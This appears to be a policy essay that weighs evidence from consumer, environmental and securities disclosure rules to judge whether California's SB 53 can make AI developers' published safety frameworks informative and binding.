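Readers have the hardest part because they must want to make the decision themselves, then find the information, understand it and use it. Patients who answer simple questions immediately after a careful explanation commonly get only a third to a half right. In one study, researchers mailed people information about how their health plans paid doctors, then telephoned to repeat it and quiz them. Most still could not answer more than half of the questions. Readers must also divide their attention among all the disclosures they receive, a problem that lawmakers never face because they consider one rule at a time.

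Because all these steps must succeed, a disclosure is likely to fail even when each step usually works. If a disclosure needs ten steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success, all ten succeed about 11% of the time.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that disclosure can displace better regulation, because it lets lawmakers say they have acted. SB 53 has the features they say attract lawmakers to disclosure, since it costs California little and leaves most technical choices to developers. But it is a weaker example of displacement, because Governor Newsom had vetoed the stricter SB 1047 before legislators turned to disclosure, and his own panel proposed stronger rules within a year of SB 53 taking effect.

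One reply is that a disclosure rule could fall far short of the book's standard of success and still improve some decisions. *TMI?*, Ryan Bubb's review of the book, notes that this standard is "full disclosure", a demanding goal that leads to documents as long as a mortgage file. Companies may also respond to a rule before most customers have read anything. When federal rules added trans fat to food labels in 2006, many manufacturers changed their recipes, so even shoppers who ignored the label got different food.

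Ben-Shahar and Schneider concede that nutrition labels look relatively successful. They cite Alan Mathios's study of salad dressing, which tested the unravelling argument in the field. Before labels became mandatory, makers of low-fat dressings already disclosed their fat content. Makers of other dressings could stay silent, so shoppers could not tell which of those had the most fat. Sales of the fattiest dressings fell once the law required labels. The critics answer that tastes were already changing and that people who give up one fatty food often eat more of another.

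Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument applies only partly to AI. The first two parts, on lawmakers and companies, apply easily. The third is about patients, borrowers and shoppers, but SB 53 does not depend on every ChatGPT user reading a safety framework. In a later essay, *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), they advised policymakers to decide which problems need meaningful regulation and what kind would help, but a state that cannot yet tell which safeguards work would struggle to do this.

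### How many readers are enough?

Economists have long argued that only some customers need to read a contract for all of them to benefit. Sellers usually cannot tell careful customers from careless ones, so if enough careful customers walk away from bad terms, sellers will offer everyone better ones.

The number of shoppers who must reject an unfair term to deter a seller from using it depends on how much the seller gains from the term and how much it loses with each lost sale. Suppose a software company makes $50 on each sale and can gain another $1 per customer by adding an unfair term to its license. Out of 1,000 shoppers, about 20 would have to read the term and leave for the company to lose money by including it.

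*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. In an early version of the study, the median visit to a license page lasted 29 seconds, and the pages averaged more than 2,000 words. Making a license more prominent barely raises the number of readers.

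This is strong evidence about shoppers because the researchers recorded what people did instead of asking them. We should not expect ordinary subscribers to discipline AI developers by reading system cards. But the result matters less where one competent reader can tell everyone else. Shoppers who find an unfair software term usually just leave, but a researcher can publish any flaw they find in a system card.

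### Disclosed bias can make advice worse

Disclosure can also change how the discloser behaves, sometimes for the worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked participants to guess the value of coins in a jar that they could see only from a distance. An adviser who saw the jar up close suggested a value. Guessers earned more for accuracy, as did some advisers, but other advisers earned more when the guesser's estimate was high. The researchers told only some guessers about this conflict of interest.

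Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $16 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Guessers who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration. The researchers suggested that advisers may feel morally free to exaggerate once the guesser has been warned, or may exaggerate because they expect the guesser to discount the advice.

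In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) describe other experiments suggesting that feedback, sanctions and social norms reduce the harm, but they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

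Readers of a system card already know that its developer wants to sell the model, but they don't know how much to discount its claims. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports follow-up experiments in which one remedy was to show people the biased advice next to unbiased advice. For AI, that would mean showing an independent test result next to the developer's own. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but it does not require an independent result.

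### Restaurant grades

For years, the letter grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows were the standard example of successful disclosure. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began turning its inspectors' hygiene scores into grades for customers to see. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that inspection scores rose by about 5% after the change. They also found that a restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue before the grades, but that an A raised revenue by about 5% afterwards. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California.

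Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading after the Los Angeles study appeared. Fung, Graham and Weil, who described the "action cycle" from disclosure to changed behavior, treated Los Angeles as the model case.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reproduced the 20% fall but could not confirm Jin and Leslie's explanation for it. Jin and Leslie had used hospital records from 1995 to 1999. Ho and his co-authors extended these to cover 1983 to 2009 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses, which are much more numerous. In the longer record, they found one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, which occurred in the south of the state in the mid-1990s. Investigators traced it mainly to contamination at one large egg ranch. Los Angeles introduced its grades as the outbreak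 was ending.

Neighboring Orange County had the same outbreak but no grades. The table shows the salmonella cases per 100,000 people that Ho and colleagues report.

| Year | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and his co-authors then ran a placebo test, applying the original statistical model to the other southern counties as if those had introduced grades in 1998. The estimated "effect" there was equally large.

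They also found that Jin and Leslie's model relied on a false assumption. The model compared foodborne illness with other digestive illness, and Los Angeles with the rest of California. It assumed that both kinds of illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but foodborne illness was falling there while other digestive illness was rising. With the southern counties as the comparison group, the original equation gives a drop of about 24% in admissions for foodborne illness due to grading. Letting the two trends differ changes the estimate to a 2% rise, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

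Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply under the same title, stood by their conclusion but confirmed its central weakness, that the decline in Los Angeles is pronounced compared with central and northern California but insignificant compared with the rest of southern California. Ho and his co-authors tested whether grading in Los Angeles had also improved hygiene in neighboring counties, which might explain the difference, and found no such effect. It would also be odd for grading in Los Angeles to help Orange County more than Los Angeles itself in the first year.

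Grades may still improve health despite the re-analysis. Ho and colleagues say that better study designs lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects, because a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions. They also did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue. Later work supports the idea that customers respond to grades. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that posting San Francisco's hygiene scores on the review site Yelp cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A prominent warning cut them by a further 9% and made a restaurant less likely to get a second warning. So grades probably change what diners and restaurants do, but the well-known health benefit remains unproven.

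Even if restaurant hygiene grades clearly worked, they would be weak evidence that disclosure works when regulators lack expertise. A trained public inspector visits the kitchen, checks the facts and judges whether they are good enough, so diners only have to read a letter grade. Inspectors are fallible, and the Transparency Policy Project describes grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. With a safety framework, by contrast, an AI developer assesses itself by a method it chose, much like a restaurant grading its own kitchen.

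### Drinking-water reports

The evidence on drinking water is better. Since the late 1990s, federal rules have required American water suppliers to tell customers each year what contaminants they found and which standards they violated. Large suppliers must mail the report to households, while smaller ones can use less direct methods such as a newspaper notice. In 2008, Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead used this difference to study 517 Massachusetts water systems, using data from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that suppliers required to mail reports reduced their total violations by 30% to 44% and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

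Households can rarely switch water companies, so lost customers cannot explain the improvement. Managers may have feared complaints, local politicians or embarrassment. This is moderately encouraging for AI, because disclosure may work even when the people at risk can't switch to another company.

As with restaurants, though, the government had already done much of the evaluation. Federal scientists had set a limit for each contaminant, and the rules specified how to test for it. Customers only needed to see that the supplier had broken a limit.

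Fixed tests still leave room for gaming. In 2009 Bennear and Olmstead, with Katrina Jessoe, examined the federal rule on coliform bacteria. A water system that took fewer than 40 samples a month broke the rule if two tested positive, but one that took 40 or more broke it only if more than 5% did, so two positives were a violation in 39 samples but not in 40. The researchers found that some systems took extra samples, and that a significant number of additional violations would have occurred if they had taken only the required number.

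Heart surgeons faced a similar temptation when some states began publishing the death rates of surgeons' patients. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite research by David Dranove and others, who found that providers became reluctant to operate on the sickest patients. Costs rose and outcomes worsened, especially for those patients. An AI developer has more freedom than either group because it can choose both the test and the number of attempts.

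### What the Toxics Release Inventory measured

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later, Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), which resembles AI disclosure more closely because the companies supply the facts. Manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees must report every year how many pounds of each listed chemical they release, if they use more than a threshold amount of it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures, but the inventory sets no limit on releases. Between 1988 and 1994, reported releases fell by more than 45%.

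The figures were news to investors. In a 1995 article, James Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the figures were first published, in June 1989. He also found that journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher releases. In 1997, Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries.

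Investors could use the disclosures without understanding toxicology, because a surprisingly high number of pounds could be a sign of wasted materials, future lawsuits or stricter regulation. Pounds were a crude measure of danger, since a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, but every plant reported in the same unit.

The reported reductions may not be real, because plants that have no measurements are allowed to estimate their releases. They commonly do this by multiplying the amount of material they process by a standard emission factor. A plant that switches to a lower factor will report less pollution even if its chimneys emit as much as before.

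*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations of the same chemicals at EPA pollution monitors. When plants reported large drops in emissions, the monitors did not always show similar drops.

A second test used the first digits of the numbers. In many sets of naturally varying quantities, the first digit *d* appears with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), a pattern called Benford's law. About 30% of the numbers start with 1, and fewer than 5% start with 9. Numbers that people invent or round often break this pattern. If the monitor readings for a chemical followed Benford's law, the companies' figures should have followed it too. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid did not fit the pattern.

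Neither test proves that a particular company lied. Monitors also pick up chemicals from traffic, small businesses and plants upwind, so measured pollution can stay high after a factory has cut its emissions. Honest estimates and rounding can distort first digits. Across the inventory as a whole, first digits follow a pattern close to Benford's, which is evidence against widespread fabrication. But for at least some chemicals, part of the reduction that officials and investors saw in the reports probably did not happen. They could not have discovered this without an independent measurement, however carefully they read the reports.

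The same problem could arise with AI evaluations, because weaker testing can lower a model's score even as the model becomes more dangerous. California has no equivalent of the EPA's monitors to detect this.

In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) applied the first-digit test to lead figures over time and found that they became more accurate after a 2001 EPA rule that cut the reporting threshold for lead to 100 pounds. The researchers called the result a puzzle, so it does not give other regulators an obvious way to improve accuracy.

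The EPA also looks for errors in ways that require little knowledge of chemistry. According to the agency's *TRI Data Quality*, staff look for sudden large changes, reports that a plant failed to certify, identical quantities in several sections of the form for more than two years, and figures that differ from what the same plant told another EPA program. OES could compare developers' documents in a similar way. Such checks find contradictions and clerical mistakes but would miss an error that a company repeated in every report.

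Errors can also make a company look worse than it is. A ProPublica reporter investigated an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland, Oregon. The figures were on the EPA's website, but they had caused no public outcry and no enforcement. They turned out to be false, and neither the public nor the regulator had looked closely enough to be alarmed by them or to correct them.

### Laws that made factories plan

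A safety framework is a plan, so the nearest precedent is a set of state laws that required factories to write plans for preventing pollution. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash 2006) defines this approach broadly to include any policy that requires or encourages companies to adopt planning or other management practices in pursuit of a public goal. One of its examples is section 112(r) of the Clean Air Act, which requires chemical plants to plan for accidental releases.

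The Massachusetts law of 1989 shows how such a rule can work. A plant that uses large amounts of listed chemicals must trace where they enter and leave its production process, then study ways to use less and what each would cost. A state-approved planner must certify the plan. The plant keeps the full plan and sends the state a summary. It doesn't have to carry out any of the options it studied. Legislators hoped that managers who saw how much they were spending on chemicals and waste would want to change.

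Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Bennear compared plants covered by these laws with plants elsewhere, using records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, according to an EPA summary. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) found that plants under the laws had larger decreases in the total pounds of toxic chemicals they released. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by changing a production process.

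This is the most encouraging result for SB 53 in the disclosure literature. The states required someone who knew how best to run a paint factory or a metal plating shop to look for improvements, so they did not need that expertise themselves.

There are two reasons to be cautious about Bennear's result. States that passed these laws may have differed from the others in ways that also reduced pollution, such as having stronger environmental groups, and no statistical comparison can fully rule this out. Bennear also measured releases with the Toxics Release Inventory, so the doubts about self-reported figures apply to her result too. Planning could affect those figures directly, since a plant that studies its chemicals closely may count them differently. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a separate study of pollution-prevention programs, notes more generally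 that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports.

The legal requirement also seems to matter. Canada's chemical trade association created Responsible Care, a program of management codes for chemical companies, in 1985, and its American counterpart adopted the program in 1988. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. They blamed the lack of penalties for members that ignored the codes. Companies with poor records may also have joined to improve their image. AI developers' safety frameworks were in a similar position before SB 53, because no statute required developers to follow their own frameworks.

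SB 53 is stricter than the Massachusetts law because a large developer has to comply with its published framework, but weaker because no licensed professional has to certify that the framework is competent. The gain is also likely to be smaller. Many factory managers had probably never counted their toxic waste before the Massachusetts law made them, whereas the leading AI developers had safety teams and written frameworks before California required either.

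### Which conditions does AI safety disclosure meet?

The disclosure rules with the best results gave readers a common measure. Anyone can compare an A grade with a B, or the pounds of pollution a factory released this year with last year's total. AI disclosure has no such measure. SB 53 lets each developer choose its own tests and thresholds, so a "High" rating in OpenAI's framework has no exact equivalent at another company, and a developer can change its tests from one model to the next.

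AI disclosure also mostly lacks an independent source of facts. Outside researchers can test a released model to check some claims, such as whether it refuses to help with a dangerous request. They normally cannot test the version without safeguards, which would show how capable the model is. They cannot test models that a company uses only in-house, and OES receives the developer's own summaries of the risks from those models with nothing to compare them to.

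Having few readers is less of a problem for AI safety disclosures than it was for software licenses. SB 53 covers a handful of large developers, and a small group of specialists could read everything they publish. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's evidence about confused patients and borrowers applies little to such a group, provided that the group exists and someone acts on what it finds.

It is harder to predict how much pressure disclosure would put on an AI company. Investors marked down polluters because toxic releases could lead to cleanup bills and lawsuits, but most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people with no stake in the company. The Massachusetts water suppliers improved even though they were in no danger of losing customers, perhaps because their reports identified a specific failure that local people cared about. AI companies rarely report a failure that clearly in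 their system cards.

Compared with consumer and environmental disclosure, AI disclosure is weakest on feedback. A factory releases chemicals every day and a water company tests every month, so mistakes and improvements show up in the figures. AI catastrophes will probably be too rare to provide such regular feedback.

This also limits what anyone can learn about SB 53. Bennear could study the planning laws because she had thousands of plants, states without such laws for comparison, and an annual count of pounds released. California's law applies to a few companies that sell the same models in every state, and nobody has a unit for measuring catastrophic risk. Even if the law reduces the risk from those companies as much as the planning laws seem to have reduced pollution from factories, a study like hers could not detect it.

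## What does securities law show about disclosure written for expert readers?

American companies that sell shares to the public must file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises the stock market. The report describes their finances and the main risks they face. Most small shareholders never read it, but analysts and fund managers do. The specialists who might read an AI developer's safety framework are more like those professionals than like borrowers or diners, so securities law is a closer precedent for SB 53 than consumer law is. Disclosure seems to work fairly well for financial figures, with help from auditors and private lawsuits. It works less well for written descriptions of risk, which are closer to what a safety framework contains.

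### What SEC staff check

Before Congress passed the federal securities laws of 1933 and 1934, many states let officials block share offerings they considered unsound. Congress chose disclosure for the federal system instead, and the SEC still does not judge whether an investment is sound. The SEC warns investors not to believe promoters who claim it has approved an offering.

According to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019), staff review every reporting company at least once every three years, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires. They may read the whole filing, or look only at its financial statements or a single issue. They concentrate on important statements that seem to conflict with the rules or explain something badly. If they have questions, they write to the company, which generally answers by letter and amends the filing if necessary. The SEC later publishes the correspondence,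 but it does not guarantee that the filing is accurate.

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) recount one such exchange in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*. Eagle Materials, a building materials supplier, had warned that economic conditions could affect the value of its pension assets. Rufus Decker, an SEC accounting branch chief, replied that the warning was "too broad and generic" and that he could not see why the risk would be unique to the company. Decker could make this objection without knowing whether the pension fund was safe, because the warning would have fitted almost any company with a pension fund.

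The SEC's review is mainly a form check, but the reviewers know the industry well enough to recognize an empty answer. Companies also have a reason to reply to the SEC's letters, since a company that wants to sell new shares first needs the SEC to declare its registration effective. An analyst at California's Office of Emergency Services could send an AI developer a similar letter, but SB 53 does not require the developer to answer.

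### How a few readers set the price for everyone

*The Mechanisms of Market Efficiency* (Gilson and Kraakman, 1984) is an influential account of how information gets into share prices when few investors have it. It describes four kinds of trading. In universally informed trading, everyone knows a fact, such as an election result, and acts on it. In professionally informed trading, only specialists know the fact, but they trade enough to move the price. In derivatively informed trading, traders who lack the fact copy the specialists, or infer from a price movement that somebody knows something. In uninformed trading, nobody has the fact, but many traders' guesses may average out to a reasonable estimate if their errors differ.

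Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, and page 140 of its annual report discloses a lawsuit that will probably cost $10 a share. Analysts who find the passage can sell shares worth $90 for $100, and they will keep selling until the price is close to $90. A dentist who buys shares a week later without reading the report pays about $90, so the analysts have unintentionally protected him from overpaying.

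In a later article for the Cato Institute, Gilson and Kraakman restated their main conclusion that the cost of information determines how many traders have it, and therefore how well the price reflects it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Mechanisms of Derivatives Market Efficiency* divides that cost into the costs of acquiring, processing and verifying information. Mandatory filing makes acquisition almost free, but verification is harder. If a company announces a discovery worth $10 a share and traders think the announcement has only an even chance of being true, the price should rise by about $5.

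Auditors reduce the work of verifying a company's accounts. An outside accounting firm examines the accounts each year against standards that American public companies share, so analysts do not have to count inventory themselves and can compare profits across companies.

Private lawsuits make lying more expensive. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court drew on the market-efficiency argument to help investors sue as a group over a false statement. Each investor does not have to prove that they read the statement, because courts presume that they relied on a market price that reflected it. The investors' lawyers usually work for a share of the settlement, which lets the lawyers pay for experts and document review without public money.

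Prices can still be wrong. Hope and colleagues point out that the whole market underestimated risk before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Professional readers often share training, data and assumptions, so their mistakes don't always cancel out. Traders reading a system card would mainly struggle to verify it, because they cannot test the model with its safeguards removed. The share price would therefore mostly reflect how much they trusted the developer.

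### What happened when Congress extended the rules

Until 1964, the disclosure duties of the 1934 law applied to companies listed on an exchange. Large companies whose shares dealers traded directly, or "over the counter", could avoid them. The Securities Acts Amendments of 1964 required these companies to give shareholders audited financial information, information before shareholder votes, and details of what insiders owned and traded.

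Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, used this change to estimate what disclosure was worth to investors. They compared the affected companies with companies whose duties stayed the same. Shares in the most affected companies returned about 3.5% more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that the companies had begun to comply. Their 2005 working paper also estimated a gain of 11.5% to 22.1% from the first proposal until the law took effect, after adjusting for market movements and standard differences between kinds of shares.

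The larger estimate is less certain because it covers a long period in which other news could have favored over-the-counter companies. The researchers think disclosure made managers pay more attention to shareholders' interests. They could not determine how much of the gain came at the expense of insiders, who may have found it harder to enrich themselves once others could see what they were doing. In a shorter article about the work, Greenstone and colleagues concluded that the benefits, as measured by stock returns, substantially outweighed the costs of compliance.

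This is good evidence that mandatory disclosure can help investors even when the regulator does not judge the merits of an investment. But the 1964 law introduced several duties at once, so the study cannot show that written descriptions would have helped without audited accounts. The study also measures only what shareholders gained. A rule that made an AI developer spend more on protecting third parties could lower the developer's share price even if the rule worked as intended.

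### Annual reports became longer and vaguer

Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, examined annual reports by 10,452 companies from 1996 to 2013, covering nearly 76,000 company-years. The median length rose from 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. Companies repeated themselves more within a report and copied more from the previous year's report. Boilerplate increased, while references to specific people, places, dates and amounts became less frequent.

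To find the source of the growth, the researchers used software that infers topics from words that tend to occur together. Of the 150 topics it identified, three accounted for virtually all of the increase: the fair value of assets, internal controls and risk factors. New rules had expanded what companies had to disclose on each topic, and the text on each grew sharply when its rule took effect. Changes in companies' size, complexity or exposure to lawsuits did not explain the trend.

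Companies wrote more on these topics even when a new rule had little to do with their business. Those companies often used generic text, although they adapted more sensibly to the fair value rules. This is a bad sign for SB 53, because a safety framework, like the sections on internal controls and risk factors, describes how a company supervises itself and what could go wrong.

The study describes a trend but does not show that investors ended up worse off. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of “the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure”*, cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from any one of its findings. A report that doubles in length may also contain more useful information, even if that information is a smaller share of the whole.

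### Do warnings about risk tell investors anything?

In 2005, the SEC began requiring companies to describe their most significant risks in a section of their annual reports. The rule doesn't require any numbers, so a skeptic would expect every company to list the same risks.

There is evidence that risk factor disclosures are informative. Hope and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Campbell and co-authors, who counted the risk-related words in these disclosures. Companies with more debt wrote more about debt, and companies with more volatile shares wrote more about risks particular to their own business. Companies that used more risk words also tended to have more volatile shares afterwards, after accounting for past volatility. The information can also be timely. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* found that companies that updated their risk factors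 in a quarterly report had significantly lower returns around the filing date than companies that did not.

Hope, Hu and Lu asked whether specific warnings inform readers more than general ones. To measure specificity, they used software to count the names of people, places and organizations in the risk section, along with percentages, sums of money, times and dates, and divided the total by the number of words. One of their examples, "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply", has two such terms in nine words, so it scores about 0.22. The vaguer "One of our geographic segments relies heavily on one supplier" scores zero. Accounting students graded a sample of disclosures by hand, and their grades largely agreed with the software's scores.

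When a filing's risk section was more specific, share prices moved more and trading volume was higher in the three days around the filing. As a placebo test, the researchers checked whether the specificity of each company's 2006 report was related to market reactions in 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required the section. They found no relationship, which makes it less likely that some lasting feature of the companies explains the result.

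A larger price movement shows that investors reacted to the text, but not that they understood it. A second test comes closer to measuring understanding. Since 2007, Morgan Stanley has required its analysts to publish an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation of each company alongside their main one. A wide gap between the two should indicate that the company is risky. Wider gaps were followed by larger share price surprises over the next 12 months when companies' disclosures were more specific, but the gap was not a reliable guide when disclosures were vaguer. Even professional readers seem to have needed specific text to judge risk well.

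The market reactions appeared only among companies whose disclosures were unlikely to help competitors. Companies that faced a greater risk of helping competitors wrote vaguer warnings. AI developers guard their methods closely and probably face that greater risk, so investors may learn less from their disclosures than these results suggest.

Specific wording can also reassure people without making them better informed. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures* reports experiments in which specific descriptions of a risk's possible causes made participants more willing to invest, because the uncertainty felt more knowable. Specificity had a different effect when the text described a risk's consequences. A system card with exact percentages for dozens of tests could similarly persuade readers that the developer understands the danger, whether or not the tests are any good.

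### The changes that investors missed

When companies copy last year's text, any passage they rewrite should stand out to readers. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) tested whether investors notice these changes. They measured how much the language of American companies' quarterly and annual filings changed between 1995 and 2014. They then calculated the return on buying shares in companies whose filings had changed little and betting against those whose filings had changed a lot.

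The most profitable version of the strategy earned up to 1.88% a month, or more than 22% a year, beyond what standard market factors would explain. *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the strategy earned 0.34% to 0.58% a month, or between 4% and 7% a year, under a more conservative calculation that gives larger companies more weight. The working-paper version of *Lazy Prices* adds that changes in the passages on risk factors, lawsuits and senior executives were especially informative. Changes also helped to predict later earnings and bankruptcies.

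Prices did not react when the companies published the filings. Investors could apparently have made money by comparing two public documents, but most didn't compare them. This is a problem for the argument that professional readers protect everyone else, at least when the information is in a rewritten paragraph instead of a headline figure. But profits from such strategies often shrink once researchers publish them, so investors may read more carefully now.

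The result is more encouraging for a regulator with few specialists. Software can compare two versions of a safety framework, and a lawyer who knows no biology can see that a company has replaced "will" with "may". Judging whether the change makes the model more dangerous still takes an expert. But SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification for a material change, so the Attorney General could at least ask about an unexplained deletion.

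### When a vague promise is safer

American courts dismiss fraud claims based on "puffery", meaning statements so general that no reasonable investor would rely on them. "We are committed to the highest standards of safety" would probably count as puffery, but "Two employees must approve every download of our model weights" would not, because an investigator could find out whether it was true.

The risk of being sued over a broken promise gives companies a reason to be vague. Suppose a precise promise would bring a company $2 million in extra business and a vague one $1 million. The company estimates a 5% chance that it will break the precise promise and have to pay $100 million in a lawsuit. That is an expected cost of $5 million, so the precise promise loses $3 million on average, while the vague one gains $1 million. With SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for a single violation, the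 expected cost would be only $50,000, and the precise promise would be better for the company. Low penalties therefore reduce both the incentive to be vague and the incentive to keep a precise promise.

Federal law also gives companies a reason to write long lists of warnings. Since 1995, it has protected many forecasts from private lawsuits if the company includes meaningful cautionary language. Because an added warning may save the client from a suit, a lawyer who deletes one to shorten the document takes a risk.

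The SEC's case against SolarWinds shows how courts apply these distinctions to technical claims. SolarWinds sells software that companies and government agencies use to manage their computer networks. In December 2020, investigators revealed that hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates. In October 2023, the SEC sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security.

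In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. *The SEC’s Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that he allowed the fraud claims over the company's published Security Statement to proceed. The statement presented SolarWinds' access controls and password policy as strong, while internal messages and presentations suggested otherwise. He dismissed the claims over blogs and podcasts because he considered the general remarks in them "corporate puffery", and he rejected the claim that the company's formal risk warnings were inadequate. At that stage he had to decide only whether the SEC's allegations, if true, could amount to fraud.

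SolarWinds therefore faced the most legal danger over its most informative statements. But the case also shows how a lawyer can challenge a technical claim without testing the technology, because the SEC could compare SolarWinds' public statement with what the company's staff had written. The same method would work for AI safety claims if the developer's researchers put their doubts in writing and the state can obtain the documents.

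The case ended without a verdict. On July 2, 2025, the parties told the court that they had reached a settlement in principle. On November 20, they filed an agreement to dismiss the case "with prejudice", which prevents the SEC from bringing the same claims again. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the agreement does not explain what had changed since July. In the SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), the defendants gave up any right to recover their legal costs, and neither side admitted anything. In its announcement, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC said that it had used its discretion to dismiss the case and that the decision does not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

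The case ended without a court deciding whether the Security Statement was false. The SEC had new leadership by 2025, and although nobody has confirmed that this is why it ended, the case shows how much depends on the priorities of a single public enforcer. Shareholders had sued separately over the attack, and SolarWinds agreed in 2022 to settle for $26 million. SB 53 has no such second route, because only California's Attorney General can seek its civil penalties.

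### Which of these supports does AI safety disclosure have?

Some AI developers, such as Alphabet and Meta, are already publicly traded, so safety news could move their share prices. Those prices also reflect large advertising businesses, however. Anthropic has filed for a share offering. A listing attracts short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, and that profit can pay for months spent looking for a false claim. But they will look for flaws that could cost shareholders money, so they may overlook a danger that falls mainly on people outside the company.

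Shareholders of a listed developer can also sue over false safety statements under federal securities law. The SolarWinds ruling suggests that a technical document on a company's website can support a fraud claim, so a system card probably could too. But these suits compensate investors for losses on their shares, so they have nothing to recover if a false claim never affects the price. If a catastrophe exposes the false claim, the company may be unable to pay investors, let alone the victims.

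SB 53 requires no audit. Where a law does require one, as in Illinois, a safety auditor will have a harder job than an accountant. An accountant can compare a company's reported cash with a bank's records and apply rules that other accountants know. A safety auditor checking a claim that a model gives novices little help with a weapon has no such outside record and must rely on tests that experts still dispute.

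The lack of comparable numbers also weakens the other supports, because traders cannot easily tell which developer is safer and auditors have no agreed standard to apply.

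## Do published AI safety frameworks inform readers or bind developers?

A safety framework informs readers if it lets them predict what a developer will do when a model turns out to be dangerous. It binds the developer if the promises are firm enough for someone to notice a breach and act on it. A framework can do one without the other. For example, readers of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework learn that the company's leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks", but OpenAI has ruled out very little.

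Researchers have scored the published frameworks and traced their revisions. Most frameworks contain few promises an outsider could test. Developers have weakened existing promises far more often than strengthened them, and their accounts of the revisions leave out many of the changes.

### What do the frameworks promise?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve developers that had agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They rated each developer from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two of them did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. A promise that "we will" do something scored higher than a statement that "we may consider" it.

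Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers could have promised much more by adopting their competitors' stronger commitments.

Scores were lowest on the information a reader would need to judge whether a framework is adequate. Nine of the twelve developers scored zero on having a process to find kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and the other three scored at most 10%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%. No developer set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on the share of attempts to trick the model that succeed.

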